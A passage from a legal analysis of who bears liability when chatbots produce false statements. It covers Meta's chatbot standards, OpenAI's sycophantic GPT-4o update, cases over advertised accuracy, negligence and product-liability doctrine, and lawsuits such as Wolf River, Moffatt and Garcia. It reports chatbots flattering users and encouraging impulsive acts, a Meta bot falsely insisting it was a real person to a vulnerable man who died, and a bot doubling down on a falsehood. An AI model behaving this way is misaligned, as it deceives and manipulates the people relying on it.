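Records that a company hands over in a lawsuit may be hidden from the public, but not always permanently. In *Walters*, the court sealed part of the record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal it, and neither side objected. The court did so, finding that nobody had shown a privacy harm that clearly outweighed the public interest (Superior Court of Gwinnett County, *Order Unsealing Records*, 2025). A journalist looking into another developer could make the same request.

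### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot answers employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

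The standards allowed some false content. A chatbot could write an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. The document called the claim "verifiably false". A chatbot could also say that advanced colon cancer is usually treated by poking the patient's stomach with "healing quartz crystals". The document described this answer as obviously incorrect but allowed it "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

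None of this is evidence that Meta intended to deceive anyone. The document described acceptable answers as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it set a minimum standard. Other employees may have been working on accuracy. The document also prohibited definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend". And a reader who sees a story labelled untrue isn't being asked to believe it.

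The cancer example points to indifference, though. Somebody at Meta considered a dangerous falsehood, recognised it as false, and wrote that a chatbot was allowed to state it. A patient harmed by such an answer would have a reasonable argument for recklessness. The patient would still have to show that the rule affected the answer, because the chatbot might have said the same thing if the standards had never mentioned cancer.

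Reuters also found that nothing in the standards stopped chatbots from telling users they were real people. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey with cognitive impairment, set off to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later.

General and specific knowledge are nearly the same in this case, because a chatbot's claim to be a real person is false in every conversation. Nobody at Meta needed a complaint or a test to know that. An accuser would still need evidence that employees knew the chatbots were making this claim. Failing to prohibit a falsehood also isn't the same as ordering it. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed chatbots to make the claim.

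Former and current employees told Reuters that the policies reflected an emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Evidence like this may exist only in people's memories. These accounts suggest a motive for loosening restrictions in general, but they aren't about false answers.

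Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Stone said that passages allowing romantic conversations with children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Markey complained that Meta revised its guidelines only after the report made them public. But Stone didn't call the rules on false information a mistake, and Meta hadn't changed them when Reuters published its reports. That makes it harder to dismiss the cancer example as a careless sentence in a long document.

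### OpenAI's flattering update

Four months earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-release test measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. In training the update, OpenAI had also begun rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it later concluded that this had probably made the flattery worse.

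OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

On this account, the release was a misjudgment. The testers' warning was vague, some of them were more worried about tone and style than about flattery, and the company reversed its decision within days. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts. He was criticizing the company's judgment, and perhaps its care, but not accusing it of wanting the result.

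OpenAI wrote this account, though, and chose what to include. If a tester had written that the model was encouraging people to stop taking their medicine, and a manager had released it anyway to attract more users, the same decision would look reckless. Only the testers' original reports could show how clear their warnings were.

OpenAI also admitted in the account that it had used its tests of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". An accuser could fairly call that indifference, since a bad result wouldn't necessarily stop a release. In OpenAI's defence, it promised to start treating hallucination as a reason to block a launch, and a model it released that summer gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than an older one.

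Seventeen days after OpenAI published this, Cason's ruling credited the company with "industry-leading" efforts to prevent false answers. Both can be true, since a company can lead its industry and still launch a model despite bad test results, and her ruling was about a model from 2023. But Walters might have had a stronger case if he had asked OpenAI's employees how they used hallucination tests when deciding what to release.

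### When the false claim is in the advertising

Employees write a chatbot's advertisements, though not its individual answers. If they advertise an error rate they know is wrong, they are deceiving customers, whether or not anyone could have predicted a particular false answer.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement after an investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

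A rate that low takes a lot of checking to establish. Suppose it means fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, and the company checks a random sample and finds none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs a sample large enough that a higher rate would have produced at least one error 95% of the time:

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

A competent reviewer would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so a sample of that size was at least possible. An investigator should ask how many summaries the company checked, who checked them, and what it counted as "severe", since a company can make an error rate look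 low by defining errors narrowly.

The settlement involved no payment. It required Pieces to explain how it calculated any accuracy figures it advertised, or have an independent auditor substantiate them. HIPAA Journal reported that the company also had to disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks. The agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one.

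Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its figures. It also disputed the attorney general's press release, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case doesn't prove that Pieces lied. It does show that a regulator can demand the evidence behind an accuracy claim without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

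The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had a clearer mismatch in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text found an accuracy of only 53%, barely better than a coin toss, because the company had developed the tool for academic writing. The final order, issued that August, prohibits Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Advertised and measured accuracy can be compared in the same way for chatbots, although the errors in Workado's tool were not hallucinations.

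A regulator can win a deceptive advertising case without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Under federal law, it has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. An accuser who wants to show deceit must also find out what the people behind the advertisement knew.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot makes errors in 1% of its answers, while its internal report gives 8%. If the head of marketing read the report and kept the lower figure because it would sell better, that is deceit. If marketing used last year's figure without asking for a new one, it is probably carelessness. And if the 1% was for short summaries and the 8% for difficult legal questions, both figures may be right, though the advertisement could still mislead a law firm. The two numbers are the same in all three cases, so the accuser needs the emails in which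 people approved the advertisement.

The FTC has also asked large developers for records. In July 2023, the Washington Post published a demand in which the agency asked OpenAI for details of complaints that the company's products had made false or disparaging statements about people, and for any research on how well consumers understood the accuracy of the answers. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for harm to children. It made further demands to AI companies in 2026. These demands could produce evidence about what developers knew, but they are not findings of wrongdoing.

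### Whether warnings count against concealment

A company that warns every user about errors can credibly deny hiding them, but the warning also proves that it knew about them, as Walters pointed out. Cason treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence of care, which is reasonable for a general risk that users can guard against. They would be much weaker evidence if the company already knew that a particular statement was false. It should then correct or block that statement rather than remind users that some answers may be wrong.

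Published error rates are better evidence of openness than disclaimers. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" could describe a chatbot that is wrong once in a thousand answers or once in three. When OpenAI published o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA, it gave customers and competitors a number they could use against it, which a company trying to conceal the problem would be unlikely to do. But that figure covers only difficult trivia, and a company could publish it without disclosing how often its chatbot falsely says someone committed a crime.

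Warnings also do little for the person a false statement is about. A patient who asks a chatbot about the invented dentist may see the warning below the text box, but the dentist doesn't, and the patient may repeat the claim to a friend without mentioning the warning. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, suits over hallucinations have no future. Georgia law may not go that far. Walters cited a Georgia appeals decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which even labeling a novel "fiction" doesn't protect the publisher if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person. Cason's finding was about a reader with Riehl's experience and his copy of the complaint.

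Where a warning appears also matters. OpenAI's brief listed warnings at sign-up, in the terms of use and directly below the text box. Few people read terms of use, so the warning below the text box is by far the best evidence that a user knew about the risk.

Even a prominent warning may not correct advertising that promises the opposite. The FTC has long said in its guidance that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. In advertising quoted by Kelley Drye, Pieces offered to write up notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A hospital would reasonably take that as a promise to save its staff work, and a footnote telling doctors to check every summary against the full patient record would contradict much of that promise.

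The agency took a similar view of DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A disclaimer that the chatbot might make mistakes wouldn't have supplied that evidence, because customers know that human lawyers make mistakes and still expect them to be competent.

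## Judging whether the developer was negligent

A developer can be negligent without knowing that a particular statement was false, so an accuser who can't prove the developer knew may still have a case. This matters most for people who aren't public figures, who in US defamation suits generally have to show only that the publisher was careless about the truth, not that it acted with actual malice. Someone whose finances or health suffer because they acted on a chatbot's answer may also be able to sue for negligence.

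### What the accuser has to prove

Suppose the hypothetical dentist sues because a chatbot falsely told patients that she had lost her licence. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

A duty of care is easy to establish in her case, because defamation law already requires publishers to take care in what they publish about people. It's less certain for a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice. Courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physically injuring people. They are more cautious when the only loss is money, and usually look for a relationship in which it was reasonable to rely on the defendant's information.

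Breach is usually the hardest element to prove. A false answer doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful developer's model also makes errors. The developer holds the records of what it tested and which safeguards it rejected. There is also no settled standard for judging its conduct, so the plaintiff has to supply evidence of one, which Walters failed to do.

To prove causation, the dentist has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the false statement and that the statement drove patients away. The second may be simple to show if patients tell her why they left, but many people who read something alarming about a dentist never call.

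### Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm

One way to judge breach is to compare what a precaution costs with the harm it should prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

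Suppose the dentist's lawyer has sent the company proof that the claim is false, and blocking it would cost $5,000, mostly in staff time. If the company does nothing, the claim has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million loss, perhaps by wrecking the sale of her practice. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000, which is four times the cost of blocking the claim, so failing to block it is careless.

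The company should count only the harm that the block would prevent. If users could get around it and it removed only a fifth of the risk, it would prevent $4,000 of expected harm and wouldn't be worth its $5,000 cost, though the dentist could still argue for a better block. The loss also includes what the dentist and her patients lose, so the company can't justify carelessness by predicting that few victims will sue.

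Juries rarely do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, though the Restatement (Third) of Torts calls for courts to weigh the same factors. The numbers are mostly guesses, but we can use the formula to work out how wrong a guess can be before the answer changes. Here, doing nothing is negligent if the chance of the $2 million loss is above 0.25%.

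### Why the sum is harder before a warning

Before the lawyer's letter arrives, the company doesn't know which false claim to block. Its model could invent something about any of millions of people, and blocking ten million names at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion. So the comparison has to be between the cost of a general precaution and the harm it would prevent for everyone it protects.

The chatbot in the earlier example accuses people of crimes in 30,000 answers a year, 20,000 of them falsely. If one false accusation in a thousand causes $100,000 of harm, the total is $2 million a year. A filter that blocks half of all the accusations would prevent $1 million of that. If it costs $600,000 to run, leaving it out looks careless.

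But the filter would also suppress 5,000 true answers, including some that might have warned a parent about a babysitter's conviction. If each true answer is worth $100 to users, the filter's full cost is $1.1 million, and leaving it out looks reasonable. At $50 each, the full cost is $850,000, and leaving it out looks careless again. Nobody knows what a true answer is worth, and the accuser would have to guess most of the other figures too, because the company has the logs.

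This uncertainty is a poor excuse for a company that never tried to measure the risk. The company could ask its own chatbot about a few thousand real people and count the false accusations in the answers, which would cost very little compared with training the model.

### What the available precautions achieve

A developer can have its model search the web and base answers on the pages it finds. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results, work this way. Google says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

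Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked whether the claims in Google's AI summaries matched the pages cited for them. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and divided the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. Of these, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. These figures don't measure how many claims were false, because an unsupported claim can still be true. The credibility of the cited websites had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so citing more credible websites wouldn't fix the problem.

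Checking each claim against its citation before anyone sees it might help. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, ran such a check afterwards with HallOumi, a publicly available program that classifies statements as supported or unsupported. One summary advised keeping a child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended. But the check produced a verdict on only 12,175 of 24,060 statements, because the others either had no citation or cited pages that the researchers couldn't recover.

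HallOumi also rejects some supported statements. In 16 of the 19 cases where its result differed from the human coders', the coders found support for the statement and HallOumi didn't. A company that deleted everything HallOumi rejected would lose some true information. Still, because the tool is public, it is harder for a large developer to argue that checking citations is impractical.

Developers can train a model to abstain without losing many right answers. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini made about 65% fewer errors than the older o4-mini and gave almost as many right answers. Developers can also detect uncertain answers by asking the model the same question twice, but this loses more right answers and needs extra computing. This check might have caught the embezzlement story about Walters, which ChatGPT didn't repeat the next day, but it wouldn't catch an error that the model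 makes every time.

These measurements also help with causation. An American plaintiff normally has to show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. With a 65% reduction, the newer model would probably have avoided any given error the older one made. A company may be careless to leave out a precaution that removes 40% of errors, but on that figure alone no individual victim could show that it would probably have prevented their harm. Better evidence would come from asking a saved copy of the model the original question many times, with and without the precaution.

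Filters on named people are cruder because they block true answers as well as false ones, both about the person and about everyone who shares the name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian politician whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Another was David Mayer, a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

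Search engines can take the gentler option of showing no AI summary. Xu and colleagues got a summary for only 13.7% of their searches, and noticeably less often on politically sensitive topics. Google acknowledges withholding summaries on sensitive topics, though it doesn't publish its criteria. It could also withhold them when someone searches for a small company's name together with "lawsuit". The user would still get the ordinary links, and so would lose much less than if a chatbot refused to answer.

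The remaining precaution is a correction channel, where people can report a false statement and get it removed. This precaution is closest to the $5,000 example, because the company learns from the report exactly what to block.

### A solar company and a lawsuit that never happened

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric found that Google's AI Overviews described the company as facing a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses but never Wolf River. The complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) alleges that one summary cited four web pages, none of which reported such a lawsuit. Two, including the attorney general's announcement, didn't mention Wolf River. A program that checked the claim against those pages would have had a good chance of catching the error.

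Wolf River's executives tried Google's correction tools without success and sued in March 2025, according to *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Google replied that it had acted quickly to fix the problem once it found out. But in November, about eight months after Google received the complaint, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the false claim about a lawsuit.

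Google may have removed some versions of the accusation and missed others. The complaint quotes summaries that dated the lawsuit to April 2022 and others that dated it to March 2024, and the wording changed with the search. To correct the error, Google needed to block the accusation however its model phrased it, which is harder than deleting a sentence. That might explain a delay of some weeks. After eight months, with an identified company alleging millions of dollars in losses, the burden of a broader block would have to be very heavy to justify not having one.

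James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. The judge had let part of his case proceed that month, but the allegations are unproven. According to ASIS International (2026), Google left false summaries about two Munich publishers uncorrected even after they sent a cease-and-desist letter.

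These disputes can't show how often Google's correction channel fails, because people whose complaints succeed have little reason to sue. But they suggest that after sending a warning, an accuser should keep checking with several different searches.

Wolf River's bigger difficulty is probably the size of its loss. Its complaint lists customers who cancelled or refused contracts worth about $390,000 after reading about the supposed lawsuit. One of them sent a screenshot of the summary. This is unusually direct evidence of causation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because of such losses and because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure. But the contract prices cover solar panels that the company no longer had to supply, so its lost profit would be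 less than $390,000.

The larger figures need much more proof. Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later put its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Google launched AI Overviews to the American public only in May 2024, so Wolf River would have to separate the effect of a few months of false summaries from everything else that affects solar sales. Competitors also repeated the accusation to customers, which makes it harder to attribute the losses to Google, although a court could decide that Google should have foreseen this.

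On 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. Google had 30 days after receiving the $24.7 million letter in March 2025, but waited until June. The judge didn't address whether Google was careless, and no ruling on that question had emerged by early December 2026.

### Promises the company didn't intend

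After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline didn't give such discounts after travel and refused to pay.

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It held that the airline owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded about C$650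 in damages.

*Moffatt* is a weaker precedent for hallucination cases than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Whether it was one didn't affect the result, because the tribunal was judging the care Air Canada took over information about its own fares.

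A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a similar-sounding case. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a nonexistent campus of a real university, according to Sixth Tone. When he objected, it repeated the claim, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It withdrew the claim only when he produced official admissions documents, City News Service reported. He then sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan.

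That December, the court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that an AI system can't make a binding promise because it isn't a legal person under Chinese law. The court didn't attribute the promise to the developer either, since nothing suggested that the company had set up the chatbot to offer compensation on its behalf. The court also thought that nobody could reasonably rely on such an offer.

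The remaining issue was the false information about the campus. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault. It held that developers have a strict duty to review illegal content, but that checking every answer for accuracy is not currently feasible. For ordinary inaccuracies, the developer had to warn users clearly and use industry-standard technical measures. It had done both, and the user had suffered no actual harm.

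The two decisions can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot gave a plausible answer about the airline's own prices to a customer who was about to buy a ticket. The Chinese chatbot could be asked about almost anything, and no sensible person would expect to receive $14,400 because it made a mistake about a campus. An airline can also check a few dozen answers about its fares, while the developer of a general chatbot can't check every fact about every university.

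### Advice about health

The Hangzhou court said it would expect more of chatbots used for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. Weighing the burden of precautions against the possible loss supports this, because the possible loss in these uses is much greater, so precautions that would be excessive for a question about a campus become reasonable.

OpenAI faces at least one lawsuit of this kind. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor filed the case in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

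If the pastor relies on negligence, causation may be as hard to prove as breach. He would have to show that without the advice he would have gone to a doctor sooner, and that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the embolism or made it less serious. The full conversation would help with the first point, particularly if he described his symptoms and asked whether to seek help. He would need medical experts for the second.

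### How to share the responsibility

Users should do more checking when it is easy and mistakes would be serious. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Unlike a frightened patient asking a chatbot for help at night, the lawyers had the training and the duty to check its answers.

In most American states, a careless user receives less compensation. If a jury values the user's loss at $100,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the user, the award is $70,000. In many states, a user with more than half the fault gets nothing. Victims have reason to worry about these rules, because mock jurors in the experiment described earlier shifted some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or user when they learned that they couldn't blame the AI.

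Unlike a chatbot's user, a person it defames may have no chance to check its answers. Wolf River wasn't part of its customers' searches and couldn't check what they were told. Google argues in Keene's case that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact, given the disclaimers, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). But Wolf River's customers evidently believed them. According to Wolf River's complaint, the only warning on one summary was that generative AI is "experimental", and readers saw it only if they clicked "Show more".

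Businesses that deploy another company's model should be responsible for what they are best placed to check. An airline, for example, knows its refund rules and can test the chatbot on them before launch. The developer knows more about how often the model hallucinates, and should tell the airline. If the developer hides a bad test result, it deserves a larger share of the blame. A contract between the two companies can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it shouldn't reduce what the customer can recover.

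The share is larger still when a business has time to read the text before publishing it. Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, sued Microsoft and an Indian news site over an article that falsely linked him to a sexual misconduct trial. The Star reports that the site used a chatbot to produce the article and added Fanning's photograph, and that Microsoft then displayed the article on its MSN portal. An editor could have stopped the story with one phone call, an opportunity nobody has when a chatbot answers a user within seconds.

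### Whether the industry sets its own standard

Critics of negligence law can object that it lets developers decide how careful they have to be. If every company releases chatbots that make false accusations, a company that does the same can call its conduct normal. The Hangzhou and *Walters* rulings are both open to this objection. The Hangzhou court asked whether the chatbot's reliability reached the market average, and the *Walters* court credited OpenAI with leading its industry.

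Since 1932, American law has treated an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the definition of it. That year, Learned Hand decided a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices.

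In practice the objection still has some force, because judges need evidence that a better precaution was available, and many of the people who can supply it work for developers. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, observes that providers in China have so far defended themselves successfully when they could show robust controls, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards. A company can meet a test like that by documenting its safeguards thoroughly, even if they don't work very well.

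Accusers therefore need measurements that don't come from the defendant. The tugboat owners lost because radios were cheap and other people could show that the radios worked. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is research like that of Xu and colleagues, who published their code and data so that others could repeat the test. An expert could use similar methods to measure how many false accusations a claim checker would have stopped, how many true statements it would have removed, and what it would have cost to run. The test should use tools that existed when the chatbot gave the disputed answer, since a developer isn't negligent for failing to use something nobody had built.

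## Judging liability that needs no proof of fault

In 1944, a Californian waitress named Gladys Escola won her case against a Coca-Cola bottler after a bottle exploded in her hand. Most of the judges relied on negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor would have made the bottler pay even if it had been careful because, unlike a waitress, it could prevent such accidents or spread their cost across all its customers. California adopted his view in 1963, and most American states followed. Lawyers call this strict liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was at fault.

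Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove what a chatbot developer knew, wanted or should have done, which is the hardest part of the accusations against these developers. Winning such a case is therefore not evidence either way about malice. A ruling against the bottler, for example, would not show that it wanted to hurt waitresses.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. Few hallucinations fit this, because everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot gets the same model. A botched release comes closer to a manufacturing defect. According to xAI, Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after an update restored instructions the company had discarded, so the public got a version that nobody had meant to release.

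A design defect affects the whole product line. A model's tendency to guess when it should abstain is an obvious candidate, since every copy has it.

The remaining kind is failure to warn of a danger that users wouldn't recognise. A general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may be inadequate if the developer knows of a more specific problem, such as a tendency to invent drug doses. The injured person also has to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a warning doesn't normally excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have used a safer one.

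### Whether guessing is a design defect

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and gets a number with a reference, reasonably expects the number to come from a real source. If the model invented both, the user has a decent argument that the product is defective.

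The developer can answer that the public has known for years that chatbots make things up. Under this test, a fault becomes harder to call a defect as more people learn of it. Advertising that promises reliable answers weakens the developer's argument by raising what users expect. California's courts also reserve the test for products that people understand from everyday experience. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but few people have a settled view of how often a language model should decline questions about a rare drug.

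The other main test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Here the alternative is a model that abstains more often. OpenAI has built one that gives about two-thirds fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than another of its models.

Suppose a health chatbot answers 100,000 questions about doses, getting 95,000 right and 5,000 wrong. A more cautious version gets 90,000 right and 1,000 wrong, and declines the other 9,000. It makes 4,000 fewer errors but gives 5,000 fewer right answers, so if it costs no more to run, it is the better design whenever avoiding one error is worth more than 1.25 right answers. That is surely true for drug doses, since a user who gets no answer can call a pharmacist, but it may not be true for film trivia. The same model could therefore be defective in a health app and acceptable in a quiz game.

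This test looks a lot like negligence, because the court again compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Many lawyers think "strict" is the wrong word for it. But the court judges the product, not the people who made it, so the injured person doesn't need emails showing what managers knew, and the developer can't win by showing that its engineers were diligent. California has gone further since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That could matter a great deal in a chatbot case, because the developer has most of the test results.

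### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only if the chatbot counts as a product. The leading American ruling on that question came from a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had become attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. The suit was mostly about emotional dependence, but Garcia also alleged that many of the characters falsely and insistently claimed to be real people, and that some claimed to be licensed therapists.

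In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided which claims could proceed. The defendants, who included Google, argued that the app was a service. Conway noted that courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, and had refused to do so for video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. That complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

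Conway made the same distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained, among other things, that the app failed to check users' ages and that its characters were programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

Hallucinations are hard to place on either side of that line. "The chatbot gave me the wrong dose" is a complaint about an expression, and "the developer trained it to guess" is a complaint about design, but the design hurts people only through the expressions it produces. Conway accepted a similar link in Garcia's case, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A developer can fairly object that almost any complaint about words could be reworded as a complaint about design.

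In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a book as a product. The case involved two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking wild mushrooms, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as they would use a compass. A chatbot's dosing advice is text, like the encyclopedia, but it also resembles a chart because it gives a specific technical answer that somebody is about to act on.

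The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but found that it hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage, so the question remained open. A commentator at AEI argued that chatbot output is speech and warned that ruling otherwise would deter companies from developing generative AI.

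Conway dismissed only one type of claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. She reasoned that the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous in the sense Florida law requires and wasn't directed at Garcia herself. The product liability claims still went ahead, which shows how little they depend on proof of an intentional wrong.

In July 2025, she refused to allow an early appeal, National Law Review reports. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

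### What has happened since Garcia

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as a sign that courts are extending to chatbots the approach they developed for social media. There is some support for this, but less than the number of lawsuits suggests. Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June. In one, the state of Florida alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

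Most of the procedural rulings so far don't decide the main question. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), California's Superior Court coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI. Despite the title, coordinating the cases doesn't establish that ChatGPT is a product. In April, a federal judge declined to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The ruling, reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, addressed OpenAI's objection that the family was already suing in state court.

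In another federal case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, Law360 reports.

The most prominent jury verdict came in a social media case in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should now treat such features as products, but the jury didn't have to do so to find negligence.

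Few of these cases depend on a hallucination. The Florida pastor's suit over ChatGPT's medical advice would be a much better test of whether a model that guesses is defective.

### Whether Section 230 protects chatbot answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone defames a dentist on Facebook, she can sue the author but generally not Meta. The protection covers information from "another information content provider", and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. To use this protection, an AI developer therefore has to show that somebody else supplied the falsehood.

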